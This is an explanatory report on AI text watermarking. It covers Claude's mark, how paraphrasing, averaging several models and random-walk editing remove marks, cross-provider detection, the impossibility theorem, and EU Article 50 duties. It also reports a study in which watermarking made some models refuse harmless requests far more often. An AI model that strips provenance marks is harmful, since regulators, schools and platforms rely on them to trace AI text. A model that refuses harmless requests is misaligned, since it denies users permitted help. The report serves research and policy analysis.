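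The mark adds no hidden characters and stays with the text when somebody copies it. According to Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. The page also lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other writing as possible causes of a missing mark. Anthropic publishes no detection rates for these cases, but the ETH Zurich result suggests that a rewrite can defeat this kind of watermark even if it keeps many of the original words.

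Short and factual passages are as hard for this watermark as for a green list, because they leave few free choices. Code also leaves few, except in comments and other places where the wording is free. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured this problem with a different watermark, using an instruction-following model whose answers were typically about 100 tokens long. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in only about a quarter of the unedited answers.

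Proofreading leaves little or no mark because Claude chooses only the corrections, while a translation by Claude carries a full mark because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation would therefore test positive. An essay that Claude writes might test negative after a student thoroughly rewords it. Anthropic says the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

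A developer can also weaken the watermark by accident. According to the help page, output from some older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if the developer changes the default settings for how the model picks its words.

The detector was in private preview at the start of December 2026. Anthropic offers it to groups including regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access.

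### Whether an easily removed mark is worth having

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that text watermarks will always be vulnerable to rewording because they have to depend on word choice. Anyone can remove one by having an unmarked model, even a fairly weak one, reword the text. If providers also offer a free public detector, users can keep adjusting a text until it tests negative.

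The evidence supports him on paraphrasing. His claim that a watermark must reduce the quality of the text is weaker, since Google's live test found no measurable loss. Experiments on particular watermarks also can't establish his "always", though a general impossibility theorem gives it some support. Restricting access to the detector, as Anthropic has done so far, doesn't prevent removal, since Diaa and colleagues removed watermarks without that access.

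Proponents usually reply that a watermark can be useful even if some people can remove it. Google DeepMind (2024) said SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" but could be a building block for more reliable tools. Many people paste a chatbot's answer straight into a review site, a homework portal or a web page because they used the chatbot to save effort. A watermark can identify these texts with very few false positives when they are long and unedited.

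Removing a watermark also has drawbacks, even if they are small. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has to rewrite every post with an unmarked model and accept any loss of quality. If the unmarked model wrote as well as the marked one, they would have no reason to use the marked one. The marked model's advantage in quality shrinks as open models improve.

The share of AI text that a watermark detector catches therefore depends heavily on how many people rewrite the text before using it, which none of these studies measured. If most spam and homework arrives unedited, a detector that fails on every paraphrase could still find most of the longer texts. The same detector would be nearly useless against a careful propagandist, and a negative result does not show whether a text came from a propagandist, a spammer or a student.

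## Combining, re-ranking and steering language models

Developers can also improve text during generation, and the effect on a watermark depends on the method. Averaging several models' predictions weakens each provider's watermark, while choosing among finished drafts from one watermarked model leaves the watermark almost intact. Researchers have also tried to watermark text with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state, but the results have been mixed.

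### Averaging several models

Different models make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions can improve a text. At each step, every model gives a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws the word from the average:

p̄(v) = (1/N) · Σ p_i(v)

where N is the number of models and p_i(v) is the probability that model i gives to word v.

Suppose five providers each use a green-list watermark with their own key, and each model alone would write 75% green words by its own list. The other four models use different keys, so only about half of their words would be on that list. Averaging the five models gives (75 + 4 × 50) / 5, or 55%. In a 200-word text, the surplus of green words falls from 50 to 10 and the z-score from 7 to 1.4. Averaging just two models would lower the z-score to 3.5, which is still below the usual threshold of 4. The same reasoning applies to any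 watermark whose detector adds up a score for each word, including tournament sampling.

The mark weakens but doesn't vanish. Detecting a fifth of the surplus takes 25 times as much text, about 1,600 words instead of 64. The five providers could also pool their evidence. If their scores are independent, adding them and dividing by √5 gives a combined z-score of 3.2 for 200 words and 4.5 for 400.

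By contrast, putting several keys into one model strengthens the watermark, because every word then carries all of the marks. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) proves that n independent keys strengthen the signal by a factor of √n.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, proved a more general result about averaging. They assume that the providers' marks are independent, change each word's weight by a limited factor and favour no particular words on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every word's averaged probability then lies within

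√(log(2V/δ) / 2N) + 2η²

of its probability in an unmarked consensus of the models. V is the size of the vocabulary, and η² limits how much the marks vary from word to word. (The published first term is twice as large as the proof requires.)

For five models, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 95% confidence, the first term alone is 1.24. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for so few models, and experiments are better evidence.

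The assumption of independent keys is realistic. Anthropic says another provider's AI would have a different key from Claude's and might use a different method.

### What averaging did in tests

Wu and colleagues tested six watermarks on three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. They gave the models specially written prompts and looked for signs of a key in the answers. The resulting z-scores aren't comparable with the green-list score, but the threshold is again 4. The table shows the average scores.

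| Models averaged | Copies of Llama 3.1, separate keys | Mixed models, separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 60 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 0.1 |

Mixing different models hid the watermarks better than mixing copies of one model, perhaps because differences between the models add noise. Results for mixtures of three models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.4, so some of those mixtures were still detectable.

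On 200-token texts, at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaging five models cut the rate at which the green-list watermark's own detector caught it from 93% to 39%. The rate fell from 96% to 43% for AAR, an early watermark proposed by Scott Aaronson, and from 86% to 11% for one of the watermarks by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues call the watermarks statistically undetectable, but all three rates are above the 5% expected when there is no signal. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the green-list signal to a fifth should have left about 15% of texts detectable rather than 39%, so averaging removed less of this watermark than that calculation predicts.

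Averaging probabilities is harder when models divide text into tokens differently. Llama and Qwen treat "negligent" as one token, for example, while Ministral splits it in two. Averaging despite such mismatches gave only 34% correct answers on a test of school maths. Wu and colleagues' method, WASH, briefly leaves the choice to models with compatible tokens when a mismatch occurs, and it scored 70%.

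On the same test, the marked Llama model scored 51% and the unmarked one 57%, both considerably below the mixture. Much of the mixture's gain probably came from Qwen and Ministral, which are better at maths. The mixtures built around Ministral scored 82%, slightly below the 84% for unmarked Ministral alone. Averaging five models took about twice as long per token as running one marked model and used 2.7 times as much memory.

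WASH also needs the models' full word probabilities, which many commercial chat services don't provide. People who run open-weight models have these probabilities, but they can easily skip a separate watermarking step, so they need averaging mainly when the watermark is in the weights. ToBlend, an older method, alternates between models every few tokens instead of averaging them. It hid watermarks about as well as WASH, but its writing was much worse, scoring 2.3 on a writing benchmark compared with WASH's 4.3.

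Wu and colleagues also tested a watermark that breaks one of their assumptions by always favouring the same set of words. The marked model got 44% of the maths questions right at the weakest setting, 14% at the next and 2% at the strongest. Averaging kept the detection score below 3 at every setting. A provider therefore can't easily defend its watermark by making it cruder and stronger.

*Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtracting one model's predictions from another's, instead of averaging them, can weaken or strengthen a watermark that a model has inherited through distillation. The effect depends on which predictions are subtracted.

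### Coordinating marks across providers

Averaging cancels marks because the providers favour different words. If all five providers in the earlier example used the same green list, the averaged text would still contain 75% green words. If only three of them used it, the text would contain 65% green words, and the z-score for 200 words would be about 4.2, barely enough for detection.

Wu and colleagues confirmed this with a control experiment. They gave three different models the same watermark and matched its preferences across their vocabularies at every step. After averaging, every type of watermark still scored above 4. AAR scored 25.1, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 when the three models had independent marks.

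*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) points out that researchers have done little work on making text watermarks compatible. Sharing a key isn't enough, because most detectors work on tokens, and different models split the same sentence into different tokens. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured the problem at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the right tokeniser, detectors caught 99.6% of texts with a green-list mark and all those with SynthID-Text, but with another model's tokeniser they caught less than 2% of either, which is close to the false-positive rate.

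A detector could try each tokeniser on a list, but every attempt adds another chance of a false positive. In Wang and Li's test, trying six tokenisers raised the false-positive rate from 1% to nearly 6%. Stricter thresholds would correct this but would miss more marked texts, and the search would still fail if the right tokeniser wasn't on the list.

ByteMark, Wang and Li's own watermark, uses the bytes in which computers store text, which are the same whichever model wrote it. A shared key and the preceding bytes give each possible next byte a random number between 0 and 1. The software averages these numbers over the bytes in each candidate token, then adds a small bonus to the tokens with the highest averages. To check a text, the detector calculates

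z = √(12m) · (ū − ½)

where ū is the average number for the text's bytes and m is how many bytes it counts, leaving out repeats. A 200-word English passage has roughly 1,200 bytes. If all of them count, an average of 0.533 instead of 0.5 is enough for a z-score of 4.

The detector identified 99.5% of marked texts from several small models without being told which model had written each one. When three models took turns writing one text, the signal stayed level. It was also detectable after another participating model rewrote the text, because that model added the mark again. Generation ran at 97% of its normal speed.

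ByteMark should survive averaging too, since every participating model favours the same bytes, but the main experiments test models that take turns generating text, not models that choose each word jointly. A participant also can't protect the watermark from a model outside the scheme. Because participants share a key, a leak from one company would expose every participant's watermark.

Providers could cooperate more loosely and keep their own keys. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes splitting each provider's mark between a public key and a private one. Any platform could then check for the public part, but only the provider would hold the full set of keys. Averaging would still weaken each mark, but a platform with several public keys could pool the scores. The paper acknowledges that publishing part of a detector makes removal and forgery easier, but argues that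 the added risk is limited.

### Choosing among several drafts

In re-ranking, a language model generates several answers, and a separate reward model, usually trained on human preferences, scores them to select one. Developers use re-ranking to make answers more helpful or safer without retraining the main model.

Re-ranking can also repair damage done by a watermark. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested a green-list watermark and the Gumbel watermark (another name for Aaronson's design) on seven models with between 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters. Both watermarks made the models less truthful on a standard test, and the green-list watermark had the larger effect.

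The effects on safety varied by model. Llama 3.1 and Mistral became more willing to answer harmful requests. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more requests overall. Its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with the Gumbel mark. Qwen2 refused fewer harmless requests and gave more unsafe answers.

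A green list can have this effect because the key sorts words without regard to meaning. A word that a model needs to begin a refusal may be red, while a word that continues a dangerous answer is green. The result for the Gumbel mark is more surprising because, like Claude's watermark, it replaces only the random draw and keeps each word's original probability on average. Verma and colleagues argue that fixing the random numbers still changes which answers a model gives.

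Another possible explanation is that every chat answer follows the same few formatting tokens, so one key may supply the same random numbers for the first word each time. This could tilt thousands of answers towards "Sorry" or "Sure". Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the effect comes from the watermark itself or from one particular key. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, but it gives no figures for refusals.

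Verma and colleagues also let the models choose words more freely than most products do, using a sampling temperature of 1.0 rather than the roughly 0.7 that products often use. The damage was appreciable only above 0.6.

To fix this, they generated two to four watermarked drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This largely restored truthfulness and safety, and some results beat those of the unwatermarked models. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two drafts scores on average 0.56σ above the mean, the best of four 1.03σ and the best of sixteen 1.77σ, so a few drafts give most of the benefit. Picking the most fluent draft did not work, because fluency had little to do with safety.

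However, an unmarked model could use the same reward model and would improve by about the same amount. Re-ranking therefore compensates for the degradation the watermark causes, but a marked model still trails an unmarked one re-ranked the same way, and the provider has to generate two to four times as much text.

Re-ranking preserves the watermark because it changes no words. Every draft uses the same key, and the reward model chooses between complete texts without access to the green lists. Even always picking the draft with the weakest watermark would have a limited effect. If 200-word drafts average a z-score of 7 and typically vary by about 1, the weakest of four would still score about 6.

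Verma and colleagues measured detection on 1,024 prompts. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors missed.

| Model | Watermark | One draft | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Green list | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| | Gumbel | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Green list | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| | Gumbel | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Green list | 6.1% | 7.6% |
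| | Gumbel | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The false-positive rates didn't change either. They are between 4% and 10%, which is far too high for public use. The table covers only two drafts, but the same reasoning applies to four drafts.

With a fixed key and prompt, the original Gumbel watermark produces the same answer every time, so there are no alternatives to re-rank. To make re-ranking possible, Verma and colleagues restored some randomness to the choice of words, giving up the guarantee that each word keeps its original probability on average.

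Re-ranking reliably preserves a watermark only if every draft carries it. If the drafts come from several providers, the selected draft carries only its own provider's watermark, and if one comes from an unwatermarked model, the selected draft may carry none.

### Activation steering as a watermark

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to these numbers to make the output more formal, for example, or more positive:

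h′ = h + α · |h| · v

where h is the list of activations at one layer, |h| is its overall size, v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength.

A secret direction might also serve as a watermark tied to meaning, which could survive paraphrasing better than a green list. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion). He steered them towards formality, sentiment or complexity, or in a random direction. To detect the mark, he ran each text through the unsteered model and trained a simple classifier on the average activations.

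The table shows results for Llama after two kinds of paraphrasing. AUC measures detection, where 0.5 is chance. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and is given relative to unmarked text.

| Watermark | Perplexity | AUC, sentence by sentence | AUC, whole paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment, mild steering | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Random, mild steering | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
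| Sentiment, stronger steering | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Random, stronger steering | 1.98 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The green list was easier to detect than any steered mark when the text was still fluent. Stronger steering survived paraphrasing well but made the writing noticeably worse. On Qwen, paragraph-level paraphrasing left both marks close to chance (0.56 for the green list and 0.59 for steering), and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

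Further tests suggested that the detector was responding to a general shift in the text rather than to a hidden meaning. A random direction was often easier to detect than a meaningful one at the same strength. The signal was also about equally strong at every layer, and never strongest at the layer that Pletenev had steered. He concludes that steering causes this shift by pushing the whole text away from the model's usual writing.

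Low perplexity didn't always mean good writing, because repeated words are easy to predict and so lower perplexity. One steered version of Qwen seemed to beat the green list, with an AUC of 0.98 and acceptable perplexity, but about one in ten of its answers had collapsed into repetition. Pletenev excluded such settings from the comparison.

Pletenev's negative result covers small models, one steered layer and texts of up to 150 tokens. He didn't compare steering with a meaning-based watermark such as SemStamp, and his result doesn't rule out *SLAM* (2026), a watermark by Fabrice Harel-Canada and Amit Sahai that steers grammatical features such as tense and clause order.

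In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered two copies of the same model in different random directions, each of which changed only 0.3% of the activations, and trained a classifier to tell the copies' texts apart. Its F1 score was at least 99% for two models with about 8 billion parameters, but only 84% to 85% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy on the larger Llama from 99.1% to 89.3%.

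The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Both found that random directions leave a detectable trace. Size probably explains part of the difference, and Ardoin and colleagues also set an easier task, since telling two steered copies apart is simpler than telling steered text from a model's ordinary writing.

Ardoin and colleagues also reported that steering resisted paraphrasing better than a green-list watermark when the task was to tell watermarked text from human text. But their models could already identify their own unsteered writing almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on short news summaries. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the model's usual style rather than the watermark.

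Checking such a mark requires access to the model's activations and a full pass through the model. The pass took about a fifth as long as generating the text. Detection was no better than chance when the text came from a different family of models. A provider could check its own output, but a newspaper or school would have to rely on that provider to check it for them.

Developers more often use steering to change a model's behaviour than to mark its text. A green-list bonus should mostly survive such steering, because the software adds it after the model's internal calculations. The mark could still weaken if steering makes the text more predictable. In Pletenev's tests, moderate steering towards formality or complexity cut Qwen's perplexity by 10% to 28%.

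## The impossibility theorem for strong watermarks and its test

Tests of particular watermarks can't rule out a better design not yet built. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, a remover can erase any watermark without making the output worse. The result covers text, images and other media, and it holds even if the detector is secret. By contrast, the regeneration theorem of Zhao and colleagues is useful only for marks that barely change an image. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions on text and found that this way of removing a mark usually failed.

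### Strong and weak watermarks

A strong watermark is one that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can remove without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to at most a tenth of the words. At a minimum, its detector has to recognise an exact copy of the output.

Quality here means how well an answer serves the prompt, which need not involve any resemblance to the marked original. Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay. The student wants a good grade and doesn't care about that particular essay, so a different one that earns the same grade will do. If Q(x, y) is the quality of answer y to prompt x, the remover succeeds by finding an answer y′ that the detector doesn't flag, with

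Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

This is easier than paraphrasing, which has to keep the meaning. Someone who needs the text to make a specific claim can say so in the prompt.

The theorem is interesting only if the remover has no unmarked model as good as the marked one, because anyone with such a model could use it to generate a fresh answer. *Look It Up* (2026), which describes a text watermark, similarly says that a person who can rework a whole text well can often generate a new one without the mark.

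### The two assumptions

The theorem assumes that the remover has a judge, which can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original. It also assumes an editor, which makes small random changes and preserves quality at least some of the time. Repeated edits must be able to turn any good answer into any other good answer without passing through bad ones. The editor can be much weaker than the watermarked model and can make most answers worse, as long as the judge rejects the worse versions.

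*Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) supports the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is easier than writing one. For the second, it points out that a watermark needs a prompt with many good answers. A detector with few false positives must leave the vast majority of those answers unflagged, so a remover has many possible targets. This doesn't prove that small edits can reach them, and Barak describes the assumptions as natural but open to debate.

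### How a random walk loses the mark

The remover starts with the marked answer and has the editor change it slightly. If the judge finds the new version at least as good as the original, the remover keeps it and edits it again. Otherwise the remover discards it and tries another edit. This process is a random walk in which each place is a good answer and each step is an accepted edit.

In an invented example, a sentence has ten positions, each with two equally good words, so it has 1,024 possible versions. A secret key makes one word in each pair green, and the marked model always chooses the green one. The detector flags the 11 versions with at least nine green words, so its false-positive rate is about 1.1%.

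At each step, the editor picks one of the ten positions at random and tosses a coin to choose the word there. It has no information about which words are green.

| Edits | Average green words | Chance that the detector flags the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 9% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.1% |

After 50 edits, there is a 95% chance that the editor has visited every position at least once. If it has, coin tosses have replaced all the model's choices, and the result no longer depends on the starting version. The mixing time is the number of steps a walk needs before its result no longer depends on its starting point, within a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 5%, 50 edits are enough here.

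A walk forgets its start only if it can get from any good answer to any other and doesn't go round in a fixed cycle. Even then, it may take a long time. The mixing time is at most roughly

1 / (1 − g) · log(1 / (π · d))

where d is the tolerance, π is the long-run probability of the least likely answer, and g measures how much memory of the start can persist from one step to the next. In the example, g is 0.9 and π is 1/1,024, so the limit is about 99 steps, twice as many as the walk needs. With g at 0.9999, the first factor alone would be 10,000.

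The last part of the proof uses the false-positive rate. The editor and the judge don't depend on the secret key, so once the walk no longer depends on its starting point, the final answer doesn't depend on the key either. The detector can't distinguish it from any other unmarked answer, and so flags it no more often than its false-positive rate f. A detector that caught most of these answers would also have to flag many good answers by people.

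Zhang and colleagues prove that the remover succeeds with probability of about

(1 − f) / 2

after a number of attempted edits proportional to t/p, where t is the longest mixing time for any prompt and p is the chance that an edit preserves quality. If only one edit in ten is good enough, for example, the walk takes about ten times as many attempts. The division by 2 is there because this version of the theorem assumes that edits connect the good answers only when the marked original is of at least median quality. If edits connect the answers at lower quality levels too, the probability rises towards 1 − f, the highest that any remover without the key can expect.

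### Judges and editors built for other purposes

Developers already build the quality judges and editors that the theorem requires, because both make AI more useful. The reward models that choose among a chatbot's drafts are quality judges. Language models that fill gaps or rephrase sentences are editors, as are image models that redraw part of a picture. A tool can therefore help satisfy the theorem's assumptions even if its developers never considered watermarks.

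Edelman and colleagues argue that progress in AI favours the remover, because a stronger model can provide a better judge but doesn't make a mark easier to embed. Even the marked model can serve as the judge, since a yes-or-no verdict is too short to hold a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues also imagine a prompt with N good answers, to which a user adds an arbitrary condition that only about one in N meets. A model that could satisfy the condition would have one answer left, and so no choice of answers with which to embed a watermark. Models in 2023 couldn't follow such instructions, and finding the one answer might require searching through an enormous number of candidates. The thought experiment still illustrates how following more complicated instructions leaves less room for a watermark.

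The team also tried the method on three text watermarks in Llama 2, using a much weaker model as the editor. The average z-score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the other two watermarks weakened similarly. A detector that allows 5% false positives has a threshold of about 1.64, so it might still have caught many of the green-list texts. A detector with the usual threshold of 4 would probably have missed most of them.

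GPT-4 compared the edited texts with the marked originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie. The edited texts averaged between −0.07 and −0.09. But the scale counted only strong preferences, and the average covered only texts that had lost their watermark, so the test could have missed milder damage. The method needed the judge. When the editing model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time.

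A similar test on images weakened Stable Signature and an older Stable Diffusion watermark and slightly reduced image quality. Zhang and colleagues describe all these experiments as a proof of concept and acknowledge that faster methods exist for particular watermarks.

### Testing the assumptions on text

Harel-Canada and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles. Some prompts asked only for a 500-word story, while others specified the characters, setting and plot, which leaves fewer good answers. They tested three watermarks: a green list, the meaning-based SIR, and Adaptive, which marks only words where the model has several plausible options. They tried seven kinds of editor, from one that replaced single words to one that rewrote the whole text, and allowed each between 100 and 1,000 steps.

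Nobody can calculate g for real texts, because there are too many possible answers. The researchers instead took two answers to the same prompt, repeatedly edited one of them and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the result of the walk no longer depended on its starting answer, the model could only have guessed.

The first model identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 tests. A stronger model solved 49 of those, and a third solved the remaining four. The researchers made the task harder by using very similar starting texts and up to 500 sentence rewrites. The models still traced all 54 edited texts to their origins.

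These walks clearly hadn't mixed, but a watermark can disappear long before mixing guarantees its removal. In the ten-word example, the detector catches only 9% of sentences after ten edits, although about a third of the words are still untouched and anyone with the original could see the resemblance. Similarly, one of the essays in the experiment still discussed NASA's Artemis programme after 108 sentence rewrites, a clue to its origin that has nothing to do with green words.

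The test of quality judges is more damaging to the method. The researchers collected 795 human verdicts on whether edited texts were as good as the originals, then compared automated judges with those verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on some of the verdicts, had an F1 score of 77.4%, which the paper's abstract calls accuracy. The human raters thought about a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse.

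That judge was too expensive to use at every step of a long walk, so the removal experiments used a cheaper reward model. In the comparison, about a third of the edits the reward model approved had made the text worse. Undetected damage can build up over hundreds of steps.

The researchers counted a mark as removed if the text's final detection score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Only about 2% of unmarked texts should score higher than that. By this measure, the walks removed 26.1% of marks on average. Ten volunteers then compared the originals with 289 of the texts that had lost their marks, and judged only 117 of the 289 to be at least as good. Adjusting for these judgments reduced the average success rate to 10.5%.

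| Watermark | Removed, average of seven editors | Removed with quality kept, average | Removed with quality kept, best editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| Green list | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |

The labels for the green list and SIR may be swapped in the paper's removal results. These results give average scores before editing of 5.32 for SIR and 0.28 for the green list, but the paper's summary of the same texts reverses them. A score of 5.32 is more plausible for the green list, because its detector calculates a z-score.

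The averages understate the risk, since a remover would choose the editor that works best. The highest success rate after human review was 49%, though this depends on the volunteers' verdicts on just 20 texts. If the remover had access to the detector and could stop editing when the detection score was lowest, the average removal rate before human review would rise from 26% to 36%.

The Adaptive watermark resisted removal best, but some of its texts were poor even before any editing. They averaged 16 grammar errors, compared with about four in Llama's unwatermarked writing.

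### Islands of good answers

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect all good answers. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a little at a time would produce muddled mixtures of the two stories, which a strict judge would reject. Good answers might therefore form separate groups that a walk can't move between.

This matters less for a watermark in the wording. Each story can be worded in many ways, most of them unmarked, so a walk can lose the mark while staying within the same story. A watermark in the meaning could benefit more. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* describes one that has a model write several candidate answers, then uses a secret key to choose among them by meaning. If every good version of the chosen story carries the mark, edits that stay within that story can't remove it.

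To escape, the remover would need an editor that can switch to a different story, or a judge that accepts a temporary loss of quality. The theorem allows the story to change because it requires only an equally good answer to the prompt.

### How far the gap might narrow

Harel-Canada and colleagues show that the tools they tried in 2025 satisfied the proof's assumptions poorly on texts averaging about 660 words, which doesn't refute the proof itself. They acknowledge that their ten volunteers might not be representative, that other watermarks might behave differently, and that they could run only a limited number of steps.

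That the random walk failed also doesn't show that these watermarks are strong, because a strong watermark has to resist every efficient removal method. For example, the paraphrasers that Diaa and colleagues tuned nearly always evaded detection.

In a 2026 comparison, Wu and colleagues tested a version of the walk that repeatedly rewrites parts of a text with a weaker model and keeps only the changes that pass a quality check. At a 5% false-positive rate, it reduced detection across five watermarks from 84–96% to 24–57%. The walk still took ten times as long as generating the marked text, and it lowered the average score on a writing benchmark from 4.1 to 3.6.

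Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, found the original approach slow and inefficient on images. They replaced the judge and the editor, and the new version removed marks far more effectively with much less computation. However, their judge measured how close the picture stayed to the marked one, so the experiment doesn't show how well an automated judge can recognise a different but equally good picture.

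Better judges should narrow the gap between removal before and after human review. The 2025 test used models that newer ones have surpassed, so 77.4% is a poor guide to what a judge can achieve at the end of 2026. But a better judge won't necessarily make the walk mix faster, because a stricter one may reject more edits. Faster mixing requires an editor that can make larger changes without lowering the text's quality.

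An editor that good may be nearly as capable as the marked model. Its owner could then have it write an unmarked answer from scratch instead of using a random walk. Better open models therefore make the theorem's assumptions more realistic but also give removers an easier option. The walk is most useful to someone whose tools can improve or check a good answer but can't write one.

### What weak watermarks can still do

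Weak watermarks are useful when nobody is trying hard to remove them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-generated material out of training data, to trace exact copies and to make cheating or misinformation less convenient. For example, a company that collects web pages to train a model can filter out marked text that people have posted unchanged.

Some weak watermarks have mathematical guarantees. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a text mark can survive any edits to a small share of the text, provided that the model's choice of words is unpredictable enough. The proof that nobody without the key can notice the mark also relies on an unproven cryptographic assumption. The guaranteed share of edits is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the unpredictability per token, so halving the unpredictability cuts the share by a factor of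 about 128. These guarantees are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which assumes a remover that can change as much of the text as necessary.

Three co-authors of the theorem later helped to find an exact limit for watermarks that hide a secret code. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved that such a mark can't reliably survive if a remover can change more than a share

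1 − 1/q

of the code's symbols, where q is the number of possible symbols. For a code made of bits, q is 2 and the limit is half. Replacing every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves pure noise, so a detector that still flagged the result would also flag random unmarked content. For any share below the limit, the researchers constructed a code that does survive, as long as the changes affect each symbol independently.

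The limit applies to changes in the hidden code, which may be much larger than the visible changes to a picture. Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images carrying PRC, the cryptographic initial-noise mark that had survived almost every individual edit in Lee and Cho's tests. These changes flipped about half of the recovered signs and consistently erased the mark, although the pictures looked intact. A weak watermark's guarantee is therefore useful only if it covers the changes people make.

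Where no guarantee applies, researchers can measure how much work removal takes. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) limits each remover's effort, such as the number of model calls or candidate edits, and tracks how the success rate changes as the limit rises. A removal counts only if the text keeps its content. Although the theorem rules out a strong watermark, a weak one can still deter cheating if removing it takes more effort than the cheating is worth.

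## Article 50 of the EU AI Act and other laws that rely on marks

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply generative AI in the European Union to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. They must also make this content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reprints Article 50(2) and sets out practical steps for complying with it.

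A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, though incidental or unauthorised use isn't enough by itself. A company that retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own name also becomes a provider. The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding reading of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

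### The four requirements and the feasibility limit

The guidelines define the four requirements as follows:

- Effective: people can use the provider's detector to tell its AI output from other content.
- Reliable: the detector is accurate on unaltered content of every kind that the system produces.
- Robust: the detector stays accurate after "common alterations and adversarial attacks".
- Interoperable: marks and detectors work across different companies' systems.

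A provider has to meet these requirements with all its marks and detectors taken together, so a weakness in one layer can be acceptable if another makes up for it. Providers don't have to use methods that are still experimental or not yet on the market. Feasibility takes into account the cost of a method, but not a particular company's finances. Providers also have to update their methods as the accepted state of the art improves.

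Without the feasibility limit, no provider could comply, because the guidelines' definition of "robust" includes deliberate attacks, and the theorems of Zhao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues rule out a mark that survives every remover. The limit also means that a provider hasn't necessarily broken the law if its mark is lost. A provider whose image watermark disappeared after an ordinary crop would struggle to rely on the limit, because SynthID-O survived nearly all such changes in Google's own tests. The limit would be a much better defence for a provider whose text watermark disappeared after a thorough paraphrase.

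### Edits that need no mark

Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, AI that doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it, and systems the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission lists grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, noise reduction, compression and small colour adjustments among the exempt changes. The marking requirement covers summaries, rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, and edits that change a picture's meaning by adding or removing people or objects.

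The duty does not cover source code, including its comments, or very short outputs such as single words and image captions. These exclusions are consistent with the technical evidence, because a text watermark needs many places where the wording could vary.

Noise reduction, neural compression and translation are exempt from the marking requirement, but all three have weakened or erased marks in tests. A company that offers only translation or noise reduction can therefore weaken another company's mark without having to add its own.

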